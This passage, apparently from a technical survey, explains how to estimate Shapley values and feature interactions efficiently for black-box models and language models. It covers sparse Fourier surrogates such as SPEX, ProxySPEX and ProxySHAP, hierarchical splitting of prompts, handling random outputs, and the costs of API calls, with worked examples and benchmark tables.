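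The number of features also sets a minimum number of model calls. A regression that treats d scores as separate unknowns needs roughly d coalitions to determine them. If every word of a 2,000-word document is a feature, a very rough estimate takes about 2,000 calls, and using ten coalitions per feature takes 20,000.

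## Sparse surrogate models fitted to the model's outputs

A regression needs at least one coalition per feature if any feature might matter. Far fewer model calls can be enough if most features have almost no effect, a property called sparsity. Interactions between features can also be sparse. To exploit sparsity, an analyst fits a surrogate model, or proxy, which is a simple model that predicts the black box's output from which features are present, and then gets the importance scores from the surrogate.

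### How many calls a sparse model needs

Finding one item among 1,000 takes about ten yes-or-no questions, since each answer can rule out half the remaining candidates. Finding k items takes roughly k times as many. Compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, extends this idea to measurements that return numbers. If only k of N candidate terms affect the output, roughly k·log N measurements are enough to identify them and estimate their sizes.

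Here a measurement is one model call with about half of the features masked at random. Each candidate term would raise and lower the output in its own pattern across the masks, so every call provides evidence about all the candidates at once. After enough calls, only one small set of terms fits the results.

If five of 100 passages matter, finding them takes about 5·log2(100), or 33, model calls. There are 79 million possible interactions of up to five features among 100, but the base-2 logarithm of that number is only about 26, so identifying 200 important terms would take on the order of 5,200 calls, compared with 10^30 for all coalitions. These estimates are rough because the formula leaves out a constant factor.

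The formula assumes that the other terms are close to zero, because their combined effect acts as noise, and that different terms produce clearly different patterns across the masks. It counts only model calls, not the computation needed to find the right terms afterwards. An ordinary regression on 5,200 masks and 79 million candidate terms would need a table with about 400 billion entries.

### Linear surrogates: LIME, the LASSO and ContextCite

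The simplest surrogates ignore interactions, so N is the number of features. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin popularised them in 2016 with LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME masks random parts of the input, records the model's outputs and fits a linear formula with few terms, giving more weight to masked inputs that stay close to the original. KernelSHAP is the same kind of regression, but it uses the Shapley weights and doesn't limit the number of terms.

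The standard way to keep a linear formula short is the LASSO, which chooses the coefficients β that minimise

(1/m) Σ [ v(S) − β₀ − Σ βᵢzᵢ ]² + λ Σ |βᵢ|

Here m is the number of sampled coalitions, and zᵢ is 1 if coalition S contains feature i and 0 otherwise. The first term is the average squared error, and the second is a penalty proportional to the absolute value of each coefficient. A feature gets a non-zero coefficient only if moving that coefficient slightly away from zero reduces the error by more than it increases the penalty. A squared penalty is almost zero for tiny coefficients, so it would leave many of them in the formula.

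For the toy model f = 2·x1 + x2·x3, with the input (1, 1, 1), a baseline of zero and all eight coalitions, the surrogate's coefficients are (2, 0.5, 0.5) without a penalty. They shrink to (1.8, 0.3, 0.3) with λ = 0.1 and to (1.4, 0, 0) with λ = 0.3. A large penalty gives a shorter explanation but drops weaker features and understates the rest. Analysts usually choose the λ whose surrogate best predicts the model's outputs on coalitions left out of the fit.

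ContextCite (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) traces a language model's answer to passages in its context, such as sentences from retrieved documents. It removes random sets of passages and measures how likely the model still is to produce its original answer. It then fits a LASSO to these measurements, and the passages with the largest coefficients are those the answer depended on most.

Retrieved documents often repeat each other. If two passages contain the same fact and either is enough for the answer, removing just one has no effect. The linear surrogate gives each passage half the credit and wrongly predicts that removing one would make the answer less likely.

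### Where a linear surrogate fails

The best unpenalised linear fit to the toy model is

−0.25 + 2·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 0.5·x3

This formula is off by 0.25 on every coalition, and more model calls wouldn't reduce this error. The coefficients equal the Shapley values here, but they don't show that x2 and x3 matter only together. An analyst would expect from the coefficient of 0.5 that removing x2 lowers the output from 3 to 2.5, but it falls to 2.

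The usual measure of a surrogate's accuracy is faithfulness, or R², the share of the variation in the model's outputs on masked inputs that the surrogate predicts. The linear fit has an R² of 95% because x1 dominates the toy model. On a product alone it does much worse, and the more features the product has, the lower its R²:

| Features in the product | R² of the best linear surrogate |
|---|---|
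| 2 | 67% |
| 3 | 43% |
| 4 | 27% |
| 5 | 16% |

Language has many such effects. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler et al., 2025) gives the example of a review containing the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score words separately mark both "never" and "fails" as positive, although the praise comes from the two words together.

### The Fourier representation

A surrogate with interactions needs a building block for each group of features T. The Fourier representation uses the same blocks as OddSHAP, which are +1 when the coalition contains an even number of T's members and −1 otherwise. It also includes the even-sized groups that OddSHAP leaves out, so it can match any value function exactly:

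v(S) = Σ F(T) · (−1)^|S ∩ T|, summed over all groups T

The coefficient F(T) is the average of v(S) · (−1)^|S ∩ T| over all coalitions. For the toy model, five of the eight coefficients are non-zero:

| Group T | F(T) |
|---|---|
| empty set | 1.25 |
| {1} | −1 |
| {2} | −0.25 |
| {3} | −0.25 |
| {2, 3} | 0.25 |

For the coalition with x2 alone, the signs flip for {2} and {2, 3}, so the sum is 1.25 − 1 + 0.25 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, which is the correct output.

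The Shapley values follow from a short formula:

φᵢ = −2 Σ F(T) / |T|, summed over the odd-sized groups T that contain i

To see why, suppose the features are added one at a time in random order. Adding feature i flips the sign of the block for T, which changes the output by −2·F(T) if an even number of T's other members are already present and by +2·F(T) if an odd number are. Feature i is equally likely to take any position among the members of T. If T has an even number of members, the two changes are equally likely and cancel. If T has an odd number, the negative change occurs at one more position than the positive one, so the average is −2·F(T)/|T|. For the toy model, this gives φ1 = 2 and φ2 = φ3 = 0.5, as before.

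Products would describe the toy model with two terms instead of five, but Kang and colleagues report that an earlier method based on products failed in practice because it amplified noise. The coefficient of a five-feature product is computed by adding and subtracting 32 values of v, so their errors accumulate. A Fourier coefficient is an average over all coalitions, so errors tend to cancel. But representing one five-feature product takes 32 Fourier coefficients.

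In this representation, the variation in v is the sum of the squared coefficients, excluding the empty set's. A surrogate that keeps only some of the exact coefficients therefore has an R² equal to the fraction of that sum they contribute.

### SPEX: masks designed to identify interactions

SPEX (short for Spectral Explainer) avoids listing millions of candidates. Kang and colleagues design the masks so that they can work out the members of each important group directly from the outputs:

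1. Combine eight random patterns in every possible way to get 256 masks, and run the model on each. A transform of the outputs gives 256 numbers, each of which is the sum of all the Fourier coefficients in one random bin. If few coefficients are large, many bins contain just one of them.
2. Run the 256 masks again with some features switched between present and absent. A coefficient changes sign if its group contains an odd number of the switched features.
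3. Repeat this for different sets of switched features, and work out each group's members from its sign changes. An error-correcting code, the kind of scheme that repairs garbled transmissions, determines which features to switch. For groups of up to five features, the number of repeats grows with 5·log d rather than d, and the code can tolerate some wrong signs.
4. Do the same with two more sets of random bins. Coefficients that share a bin in one set are usually apart in another. Subtracting the ones already identified leaves other bins with a single large coefficient.

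Three sets of 256 masks, each repeated a few dozen times, require roughly 20,000 model calls for 100 features. With 1,000 features, the number of calls rises by only about half if the number of important interactions stays the same.

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews with DistilBERT, a small language model, and on two question-answering datasets with a three-billion-parameter Llama model. The datasets were HotpotQA, which requires combining sentences from several Wikipedia articles, and DROP, which requires operations such as counting and sorting. On long inputs, SPEX predicted the models' outputs for new random masks up to about 20% better than methods that score features separately. In one HotpotQA example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction SPEX found was between the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer.

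Kang and colleagues also explained a mistake by GPT-4o mini on a changed version of the trolley problem, in which the trolley is heading away from the five people. When asked whether it is true that one should not pull the lever, the model wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed the mistake to the two occurrences of "trolley", while SPEX found a four-way interaction between those two words, "pulling" and "lever". They suggest that the model may be overfitted to the original puzzle. The interaction is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

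### ProxySPEX: boosted trees as the surrogate

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of calls by also assuming that interactions are hierarchical, meaning that an important interaction usually comes with important smaller ones among the same features. For example, if a group of three words matters, some of its pairs and single words usually do too.

To test this, they took the largest Fourier coefficients for 20 film reviews and 20 captioned images. For each coefficient's group of features, they removed one feature at a time and checked whether the smaller group also had one of the largest coefficients. On average, it did in more than 80% of cases.

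Hierarchy suits boosted trees. A tree splits on a feature only if that split reduces the error, then looks for further splits within each branch. It can therefore build up to a three-way interaction if the first feature has some effect alone and the second has some effect given the first. ProxySPEX uses such trees in four steps:

1. Mask random sets of features and query the model on each masked input.
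2. Fit boosted trees that predict the output from which features are present.
3. Extract the trees' Fourier coefficients and keep the largest.
4. Re-estimate the remaining coefficients by regression on the same data, if this improves predictions on held-out masks.

The extraction in step 3 works upwards from the leaves. If a group has coefficient L in the "absent" branch of a split on feature i and R in the "present" branch, the combined tree has coefficient (L + R)/2 for that group and (L − R)/2 for the group with i added. For x2·x3, the tree first splits on x2, then on x3 if x2 is present. The x3 split has leaves 0 and 1, which gives 0.5 for the empty set and −0.5 for {3}. The branch where x2 is absent is always 0, so combining the two gives 0.25 for the empty set, −0.25 for {2} and {3}, and 0.25 for {2, 3}. The coefficients of the three nonempty groups match the earlier table.

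About 200 coefficients were enough to match the R² of the full set of tree coefficients on film reviews and captioned images. Butler and colleagues used up to 8·d·log2(d) masks. They justify the d·log(d) factor by the compressed-sensing formula, assuming that the number of important terms grows in proportion to d, and 8 is the largest multiplier they tried. For 256 words, log2(d) is 8, so the maximum is 8 · 256 · 8 = 16,384 calls. The table assumes that each call takes one second and costs a tenth of a cent.

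| Features | Calls | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3,072 | 51 minutes | $3 |
| 128 | 7,168 | 2 hours | $7 |
| 256 | 16,384 | 4.6 hours | $16 |
| 512 | 36,864 | 10 hours | $37 |

For a 256-word input, this is 64 calls per feature, within the 10 to 100 that sampling methods for Shapley values use. ProxySPEX needs about as many calls as those methods, but it uses them to identify interactions.

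Butler and colleagues compared it with SPEX and the LASSO on four datasets:

| Dataset | Model | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | DistilBERT | 256–512 words |
| HotpotQA | Llama 3 | 64–128 sentences |
| DROP | Llama 3 | 256–512 words |
| Captioned images (MS-COCO) | CLIP | 60–85 image patches and words |

ProxySPEX had an R² roughly 15% to 25% higher than the LASSO's on average. It matched SPEX on the film reviews and captioned images with about a tenth of the model calls. The speedup was smaller, about threefold for DistilBERT and fivefold for CLIP, because fitting the trees also takes time. It should be closer to tenfold for slower models.

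On most of these tasks, SPEX did no better than the LASSO even with the largest budget, so allowing for interactions doesn't always make a method more accurate. SHAP values did much worse than the LASSO in Kang and colleagues' experiments, with an R² below zero, which means they predicted the outputs worse than a constant would. But they are meant to divide up one prediction, so R² on random masks may not be a fair test of them.

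The features can also be parts of the model itself. Butler and colleagues treated 96 attention heads in a Llama model as features. They switched off 5,000 random subsets of the heads and measured the model's accuracy on history questions each time, which took about 2.5 hours in total on one graphics processor. The model stayed more accurate when they used the surrogate, rather than the LASSO, to choose which heads to remove.

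### FourierSHAP: one surrogate for every prediction

SPEX and ProxySPEX fit a new surrogate for each input. Gorji, Amrollahi and Krause (2024), in *SHAP values via sparse Fourier representation*, instead compute one sparse Fourier expansion of the whole model, so the analyst makes all the model calls up front and can then explain any prediction. Their method, FourierSHAP, requires inputs that are 0 or 1, so analysts have to turn each category into its own yes-or-no column and divide continuous columns into ranges.

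For k important terms with at most q features each, the number of model calls grows with k·q·log d, where d is the number of columns. With 1,000 terms, five features per term and 100 columns, that is about 33,000 calls before multiplying by a constant factor. Sampling coalitions separately for 1,000 predictions takes roughly 10 million calls.

After the expansion, a formula gives the SHAP values without further model calls. For each term, it counts the features that differ between the explained row and each background row. Those features share the term's effect equally if the count is odd and get nothing if it is even. The same rule applies to the Fourier coefficients of v. Changing the background data only requires repeating this calculation.

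Gorji and colleagues tested the method on three protein datasets and one about tuning graphics processors, with 13 to 236 features. The models were two neural networks and two tree ensembles. Once the expansion was available, computing SHAP values was 10 to 10,000 times faster than with an improved version of KernelSHAP. The expansion usually takes the most computation, so the method is worthwhile only for explaining many predictions.

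There are theoretical reasons to expect these models to be sparse. A tree of depth D has at most about 4^D non-zero coefficients, because it has up to 2^D leaves and each leaf involves up to 2^D groups of features. For neural networks with 0-or-1 inputs, the reason is a "spectral bias" towards functions whose interactions each involve few inputs. Researchers have proved versions of this bias for extremely wide networks and observed it in ordinary ones. But there can still be many such interactions, as with PolySHAP's triples.

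FourierSHAP's accuracy also depends on which inputs the analyst cares about. Gorji and colleagues measured it on random rows of zeros and ones. If 20 columns represent the possible values of one category, a random row sets about ten of them to one, which never happens in real data. The expansion may therefore use many of its terms to describe the model's behaviour on inputs that never occur. In *SHAP zero Explains Biological Sequence Models with Near-zero Marginal Cost*, Tsui, Musharaf and colleagues (2025) also spread the computation of one expansion over many explanations, for models of biological sequences.

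### ProxySHAP: correcting the trees' errors

ProxySPEX returns the interactions of the fitted trees, which may differ from those of the black box no matter how many calls the analyst makes. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, May 2026) introduced ProxySHAP, which can correct for this difference. RegressionMSR corrects single-feature values for the trees' leftover error, and ProxySHAP extends that correction to interactions.

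ProxySHAP also avoids the Fourier coefficients, which can be very numerous for deep trees. Thies and colleagues derived a formula that gives each interaction score in one pass over the leaves. In most of their tests, it was from 2 to more than 10,000 times faster than using the Fourier coefficients, so the analyst can use deeper trees without discarding small coefficients.

The correction does not always help. Its noise grows only with the logarithm of d for single-feature scores, but for interactions of q features, the bound on its variance grows with d^(q−1)/m, where m is the number of coalitions. In the tests, the correction improved pairwise scores with up to 90 features when the budget was large, but it made three-way estimates worse with more than 30 features, even with large budgets. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 features.

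ProxySHAP generally had the lowest error for pairwise and three-way interactions, often by several orders of magnitude, in a comparison with other estimators on 54 datasets of tables, images, text, molecules and image–text pairs. KernelSHAP-IQ, a regression with a term for each interaction, was sometimes better for pairs when there were around 30 features and a large budget. The comparison was somewhat unfair to ProxySPEX, which normally tunes its own trees but here used the same default trees as ProxySHAP.

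Tuning made a large difference to ProxySHAP. With more than 1,000 features, 2,000 shallow trees worked much better than the default of 100 deeper ones. An analyst should therefore compare several settings on held-out coalitions, which requires no extra model calls.

### Why trees are good at imitating trees

In 24 of the 54 datasets, the model being explained was a set of boosted trees. These include every table with more than 25 features and all three datasets with more than 1,000. Thies and colleagues acknowledge that explaining boosted trees may favour a tree-based surrogate.

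The advantage arises because the value function v of a tree ensemble is itself a tree ensemble. With a single baseline, the model reaches a given leaf exactly when certain features are present and certain others are missing, and a tree that splits on the presence of features can represent that rule perfectly. Averaging over background rows only adds more trees of the same kind. The surrogate therefore has the right form, which isn't generally true for a neural network.

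The other 30 datasets provide better evidence, and ProxySHAP also did well on these. They cover image classifiers, language models and TabPFN, the network that makes predictions for new tables without retraining. But most have 25 features or fewer, because Thies and colleagues had to evaluate every coalition to get the exact answer. One exception is a neural network for molecules, which has 35 features and a specialised method for computing the exact answer. A linear surrogate with interaction terms beat the trees on that network.

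For CLIP, with 60 to 72 features, there was no exact answer to compare with, but ProxySHAP's explanations predicted the model's behaviour better than those of both ProxySPEX and a regression designed for the task. The correction didn't help and made the computation about ten times slower. For large neural networks, there is good evidence that tree surrogates predict outputs on masked inputs, but much less evidence that the surrogates' individual interaction scores are right.

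### When effects are dense or not hierarchical

Sparse surrogates fail when many small effects add up. The extreme case is a model that outputs 1 only if all 20 of its features are present and 0 otherwise. It has more than a million Fourier coefficients, all of the same tiny magnitude, so keeping the largest 200 is useless. For 20 features, ProxySPEX samples 691 random masks, which have less than a 0.1% chance of including the one coalition for which the model outputs 1. The surrogate would almost certainly give every feature a score of zero, although each has a Shapley value of 0.05.

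Testing on held-out random masks wouldn't reveal this error, because they would almost certainly miss the same coalition. In a 256-word text, random masks nearly always keep between 104 and 152 words, so neither the fitting data nor the test data includes nearly complete texts. ProxySHAP reduces this problem by sampling all coalition sizes equally often.

*SHAP values through General Fourier Representations* (2025) proves an upper bound on the error from discarding terms, and this bound depends on the terms' combined size. Discarding a few small terms therefore adds little error, but discarding a very large number of them can add a lot.

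Trees can also fail on a sparse model if its interactions aren't hierarchical. Boosted trees did poorly on an artificial example that Butler and colleagues built from ten random groups of five features, with a Fourier coefficient for each group and none for smaller groups. When the output depends only on whether the number of present features in a group is odd or even, knowing whether one feature is present doesn't help predict it. A tree must therefore make four splits with no apparent benefit before the fifth one helps. SPEX doesn't need smaller interactions to find larger ones, so it is the more natural choice for such models, though it needs about ten times as many model calls.

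It is unclear how common hierarchy is in large language models. Butler and colleagues measured it directly only in DistilBERT and CLIP, which are small and don't generate text. ProxySPEX's good results on the Llama tasks are only indirect evidence that hierarchy is common there too.

### Tensor networks instead of sparsity

Heidari, Li and Rabusseau (2025), in *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks*, replace sparsity with the assumption that the coefficients follow a regular pattern. Their surrogate, TN-SHAP, can have a non-zero coefficient for every group of features, but it stores them as a network of small connected tables instead of one list of 2^d numbers. The product of 20 features, an ideal case, has about a million Fourier coefficients, but a tensor network needs only one small table per feature to represent it. When fitting the surrogate, the analyst still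 has to include the rare coalitions that matter.

To score feature i, TN-SHAP sets all the other features to a strength t between absent and present, and compares the surrogate's output with and without i. Repeating this for d values of t gives the totals by coalition size, as in the proof by Van den Broeck and colleagues. This takes 2d evaluations of the surrogate per feature, or 20,000 for all the scores with 100 features, and no further calls to the black box.

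On standard tabular datasets, Heidari and colleagues report that TN-SHAP was 25 to 1,000 times faster than KernelSHAP-IQ at similar accuracy, with the computation for fitting the surrogate shared among similar inputs. They also prove that if the surrogate's error is at most ε on every coalition, the error in each Shapley value is at most 2ε. An analyst can't verify the bound on the surrogate's error by sampling, because held-out coalitions show the typical error but not the largest one.

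## Fewer input units and cheaper calls for language models

Sparse surrogates such as SPEX, ProxySPEX and ContextCite reduce the number of model calls per feature. But every call to a large language model takes time and money, and a ten-page document has several thousand tokens (words or pieces of words), each of which can be a feature. Language models also cause two problems that models for tabular data usually don't. They often choose each token of the answer partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. And many commercial interfaces return only text, whereas importance measures need a number.

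### The price of one explanation

*Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) lists OpenAI's price for GPT-4o as $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Prices change often, so the calculation below may need updating.

Suppose the prompt has 4,000 tokens and the answer has 100. Random masks remove half the prompt on average, so a typical call uses 2,000 input tokens ($0.005) and 100 output tokens ($0.001), for a total of $0.006. The table assumes ten coalitions per feature and one second per call.

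| Each feature is a | Features | Calls | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 4,000 | 40,000 | $240 | 11 hours |
| Sentence of 20 tokens | 200 | 2,000 | $12 | 33 minutes |
| Paragraph of 200 tokens | 20 | 200 | $1.20 | 3 minutes |

Even with only 20 paragraphs, exact Shapley values would take about a million calls and cost $6,300. Models that reason before answering cost more, because users usually pay for the reasoning as output. At the same prices, 2,000 tokens of reasoning would raise the cost of a call from $0.006 to $0.026.

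An explanation can easily cost more than it saves. Liu and colleagues consider a user who wants to shorten a prompt by deleting unhelpful examples. Explaining 50 test cases with 1,000 calls each costs more than $100. Removing 400 tokens from the prompt then saves a tenth of a cent per call, so the user needs 100,000 calls to recover the money.

### Turning an answer into a number

If the interface reveals token probabilities, the analyst can score the original answer by its probability, as ContextCite does. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, average the log-probability over the answer's ℓ tokens:

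v(S) = (1/ℓ) Σ log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, S)

Here yₜ is token t of the original answer and S is the part of the prompt that remains. Suppose the answer is "in Houston", and each of its two tokens has a probability of 0.9 given the full prompt. If removing one sentence lowers the probability of "Houston" to 0.01, v falls from −0.11 to −2.36, so the sentence gets a leave-one-out score of 2.25. In an answer of 100 tokens, the same change would lower the average by only 0.045. For long answers, scoring only the tokens that matter can therefore be better.

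When the interface does not return probabilities, the analyst has to generate a new answer for each shortened prompt and measure how similar it is to the original answer. One option is to convert both answers into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and compare those. Another is BERTScore, which uses a small language model to match the words of the two answers. A third is to use a model trained to judge whether one statement follows from another.

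These measures can give very different explanations. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared the rankings of input units using Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Rankings based on five similarity measures had correlations of only 0.43 to 0.58 with the log-probability ranking on news summaries, and 0.44 to 0.47 on a question-answering task. The similarity measures agreed better with each other, at 0.68 to 0.95 on the summaries and 0.77 to 0.89 on question answering. Two analysts could therefore rank the same sentences differently just because only one has access to the model's probabilities.

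Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend log-probability where it is available and found BERTScore to be the closest substitute. In their survey of 88 machine learning practitioners, 57% thought the BERTScore explanations were more faithful to the model and 35% thought the log-probability ones were. But the participants couldn't see what the model had relied on, so their answers show only which explanations looked convincing. Similarity measures can also miss small changes that matter, such as a change from "take 5 mg" to "take 50 mg", which could be dangerous.

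### When the same prompt gives different answers

The Shapley formula assumes that each coalition has one fixed value. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, examined what happens when the value changes from call to call. With two features, the Shapley values are

φ1 = ½[v(1) − v(none)] + ½[v(1, 2) − v(2)]

φ2 = ½[v(2) − v(none)] + ½[v(1, 2) − v(1)]

The value v(1) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it normally cancels when the scores are added. If the analyst calls the model separately for each appearance and gets 0.6 and then 0.8, a difference of −0.1 remains. The scores no longer add up to the difference between the values of the full and the empty prompt, which violates efficiency.

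The simplest solution is to cache the first result for each coalition and reuse it. This restores the efficiency property and reduces the number of calls from d·2^d to 2^d, or from 10,240 to 1,024 for ten features. KernelSHAP and similar regressions already use one value per coalition, so caching doesn't reduce the number of calls they need.

But caching doesn't make the scores less random. Another run would store different answers and produce different scores that also add up correctly. Naudot and colleagues warn that cached explanations can make a model look more predictable than it is.

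They also show that symmetry and the dummy property hold without caching, but only in a limited sense. A feature is sure to score zero if every observed value is the same with and without it. When answers are random, the values rarely match, even if the feature has no effect on the probabilities of different answers. Irrelevant words can therefore get non-zero scores, even with caching.

Calling the model several times per coalition and averaging the results reduces the noise. Four calls halve the standard deviation but raise the cost of explaining the 20 paragraphs from $1.20 to $4.80. Averaging doesn't restore efficiency if the analyst draws new answers each time a coalition appears in the formula. Storing each coalition's average and reusing it reduces the noise and restores efficiency.

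Two methods also avoid most of the randomness without extra calls. The first uses the log-probability of a fixed answer, which doesn't require generating any text. The second sets the model's temperature, which controls how random its choices are, to zero. With this setting, the scores describe the model's most probable answers, which may not be what users see at a higher temperature.

Naudot and colleagues tested several methods on GPT-4.1 mini, asking it for a diagnosis based on four to ten symptoms. Measured against Shapley values computed without caching, cached Shapley values were the most consistent as the number of symptoms changed, and leave-one-out scores fluctuated the most. A third method, which computes Shapley values for three neighbouring symptoms at a time and always keeps the others, was in between. It takes 64 calls for ten symptoms instead of 1,024, but it violates efficiency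 and symmetry, and if two distant symptoms matter only together, it gives each of them full credit. The comparison is only a rough guide because the uncached values used as the standard were also random.

### Sentences first, then words

Most sentences in a long document have little to do with a particular answer, so scoring all their words separately is wasteful. MExGen, the method by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, splits only the important ones:

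1. Divide the prompt into large units, such as paragraphs or sentences.
2. Score each unit.
3. Choose a few units with high scores and split them into smaller ones, such as phrases or words.
4. Score the new mixture of large and small units, and repeat if necessary.

In the price example, the analyst could start with 20 paragraphs, split the top three into ten sentences each, and then split the top three sentences into 15 words each. The three rounds would have 20, 47 and 89 units. At ten calls per unit, they would take 1,560 calls in total, compared with 30,000 for scoring all 3,000 words at once.

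MExGen can use different scoring methods, the cheapest of which is leave-one-out, with one call per unit. C-LIME fits a linear surrogate using five or ten calls per unit and removes only a few units at a time. This keeps the masked prompts close to the original but makes them longer, so a call in the price example would cost up to $0.011 instead of $0.006. The three rounds would then cost about $17, still far below the $180 for scoring every word.

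Monteiro Paes and colleagues removed the top-ranked units until 20% of the tokens were gone, measuring how much the answer changed as they removed them. They compared MExGen with PartitionSHAP, a method in the standard SHAP software that groups neighbouring tokens, and gave PartitionSHAP at least as many model calls as MExGen. The table shows three of the eight combinations of dataset and model. Higher numbers mean the method found more influential units, but the numbers are comparable only within a row.

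| Dataset and model | C-LIME | Leave-one-out | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (XSUM), Llama 3 8B | 22.4 | 22.1 | 20.2 |
| News summaries (CNN/Daily Mail), Flan-UL2 | 32.1 | 32.1 | 33.2 |
| Questions (SQuAD), Llama 3 8B | 56.4 | 54.9 | 38.5 |

PartitionSHAP did better only in the second row. Leave-one-out was never more than about 10% below the best version of MExGen, and it needs only a fifth to a tenth as many calls as C-LIME. This makes it a good first choice for finding the most important sentences, unless the document contains repeated passages. Duplicate paragraphs all get low scores, so MExGen never splits them.

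A language model can rank the units itself in one call. On the CNN/Daily Mail summaries, DeepSeek-V3's ranking scored 13.5, close to C-LIME's 14.1. But on XSUM it scored 10.5 against 12.7, and the smaller Granite 3.3 model scored only 9.5 against 18.9 when C-LIME could use log-probabilities. The model's ranking is just more generated text, so the user still needs to remove units to check it.

Like grouped permutation, MExGen can miss words whose effects cancel out within a sentence. Splitting a few randomly chosen low-scoring sentences to look for such cases takes little extra computation.

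### Grouping a code prompt by meaning

Some prompts, especially in programming, divide more naturally into units other than sentences. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (Vitale, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduced FeatureSHAP, which divides prompts into parts that programmers would recognise. For requests to write code, GPT-4.1 mini separates the task description from details such as constraints and the required output. For requests to summarise code, a parser divides the code into its main statements.

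FeatureSHAP then removes parts of the prompt and compares the new output with the original. It compares summaries using BERTScore and code using CodeBLEU, which accounts for wording, syntax and data flow. Vitale and colleagues chose not to check whether the code passes its tests, because if the original program fails, a completely different program that also fails would count as no change.

They compared the method with TokenSHAP, which treats each token as a feature. These are the averages for code-writing requests, with time and cost measured on GPT-4.1 nano:

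| | FeatureSHAP | TokenSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Coalitions | 7 | 142 |
| Time | 15 seconds | 51 seconds |
| Cost | $0.002 | $0.015 |

FeatureSHAP used so few coalitions partly because Vitale and colleagues chose the smallest sampling setting. Exact Shapley values for seven parts would take 128 coalitions. Seven coalitions give little information about how the parts work together, so the scores are closer to leave-one-out scores than to Shapley values.

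The accuracy test added an irrelevant sentence to each prompt and kept only the cases where the output stayed exactly the same. The scores for each prompt add up to 1, and the irrelevant sentence should get close to 0. For code-writing requests to GPT-4.1 nano, its average score was 0.029 with FeatureSHAP, 0.102 with TokenSHAP and 0.180 with random scoring. This is a fairly easy test, because keeping only unchanged outputs guarantees that removing the sentence from the full prompt has no effect. It also doesn't show whether the scores of the relevant parts are right.

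The choice of groups can affect the scores of features outside them. Suppose a model outputs 1 if three words are all present and 0 otherwise. Each word has a Shapley value of 1/3. If the analyst groups two of them, the group and the remaining word each get 1/2, so the third word's score rises even though the model is the same. Interactions between only two features don't cause this, because they are split equally with or without grouping.

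Groups that change from run to run are therefore a problem. When Vitale and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini divide each prompt ten times, the most common division of a prompt appeared in 86% of its runs on average, but in only 20% for the least stable prompt. Saving one division and reusing it makes explanations comparable, though that division may not be the right one.

In a survey, 37 people, mostly students and researchers, generally found the explanations faithful and useful, with a median rating of 4 out of 5. One participant worried about accepting code that handled the highlighted requirements well and ignored the others. This is a real risk, because the model may have overlooked a requirement with a low score.

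### Making each call faster

*TextGenSHAP* (Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues, 2023) combines a hierarchy like MExGen's with faster ways of running the model. It scores documents first, then sentences in the important documents, then words in the important sentences.

TextGenSHAP speeds up the model mainly through speculative decoding. Language models normally write one token at a time, and each token requires another run of the part of the network that writes the answer. But removing a few words from a prompt often leaves the answer unchanged. If the question is who won the first Nobel Prize in Physics, most of the shortened prompts might produce either "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" or "Marie Curie". TextGenSHAP stores every answer the model has produced so far in a tree, and a single run checks whether the model would produce one of them again. If not, the model writes its answer in the usual way,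 and the method adds it to the tree. This shortcut doesn't change the answers.

Enouen and colleagues timed one explanation with ten documents and 100 random feature orders on one graphics processor. The table shows their fastest settings.

| Model | Ordinary Shapley sampling | With the hierarchy | With speculative decoding too |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-large | 12.3 hours | 49 minutes | 10 minutes |
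| T5-XXL | 20.3 hours | 2.0 hours | 1.1 hours |

Most of the improvement came from the hierarchy, which made the explanations 10 to 15 times faster. Speculative decoding made them another 1.8 times faster for T5-XXL and 4.9 times faster for T5-large. People with only query access can't change how the model runs, but they can use the hierarchy and so still get most of the speedup. The hierarchy's speed depends on how many units it leaves unsplit. With a lower threshold for splitting, explanations for T5-XXL took 4.2 hours even with speculative decoding.

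Using 10 random orders instead of 100 reduced the time for T5-XXL to five minutes, although the random error should be about three times as large. For a version of T5 that processes each document separately, the method can store the processed documents and rerun only the part that combines them. Scoring whole documents then took 8.5 seconds instead of more than five minutes.

TextGenSHAP also handles generated text differently, treating the features as voters and each distinct answer as a candidate. It credits a feature for making a candidate more probable. This avoids having to choose a similarity measure, but the method ignores cases where a feature makes a candidate less probable, so the scores don't always add up to the total.

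An analyst who can modify how the model runs can often compute gradients too, which takes far fewer runs than removing features.

### Borrowing explanations from a cheaper model

Liu and colleagues reduce the price per call by explaining a cheaper model instead. They assume that language models often respond to the same parts of a prompt, and they check this in two ways before using an explanation:

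- For each task, they compute explanations from both models for up to 50 inputs. The cheap model passes if its explanations predict the expensive model's outputs on masked inputs at least 90% as accurately as the expensive model's own explanations do.
- For each new input, they check that both models give the same answer. If they don't, the method explains the expensive model directly.

The experiments covered 12 models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3, and several sizes of Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. The main tasks were judging the sentiment of film reviews, answering multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark, and writing short answers to questions people had typed into Google. Each explanation used LIME or KernelSHAP with 1,000 masked inputs. Explanations from the 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen models were more than 90% as accurate for GPT-4o as GPT-4o's own explanations.

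Liu and colleagues report a saving of 88%, but savings varied widely by task. The table shows how many times cheaper LIME explanations of GPT-4o became, with the cost of both checks included.

| Task | Cheap models through a paid interface (average) | Best cheap model run locally |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8.7 | 14.2 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 3.4 | 5.6 |
| Short answers | 5.7 | 10.5 |

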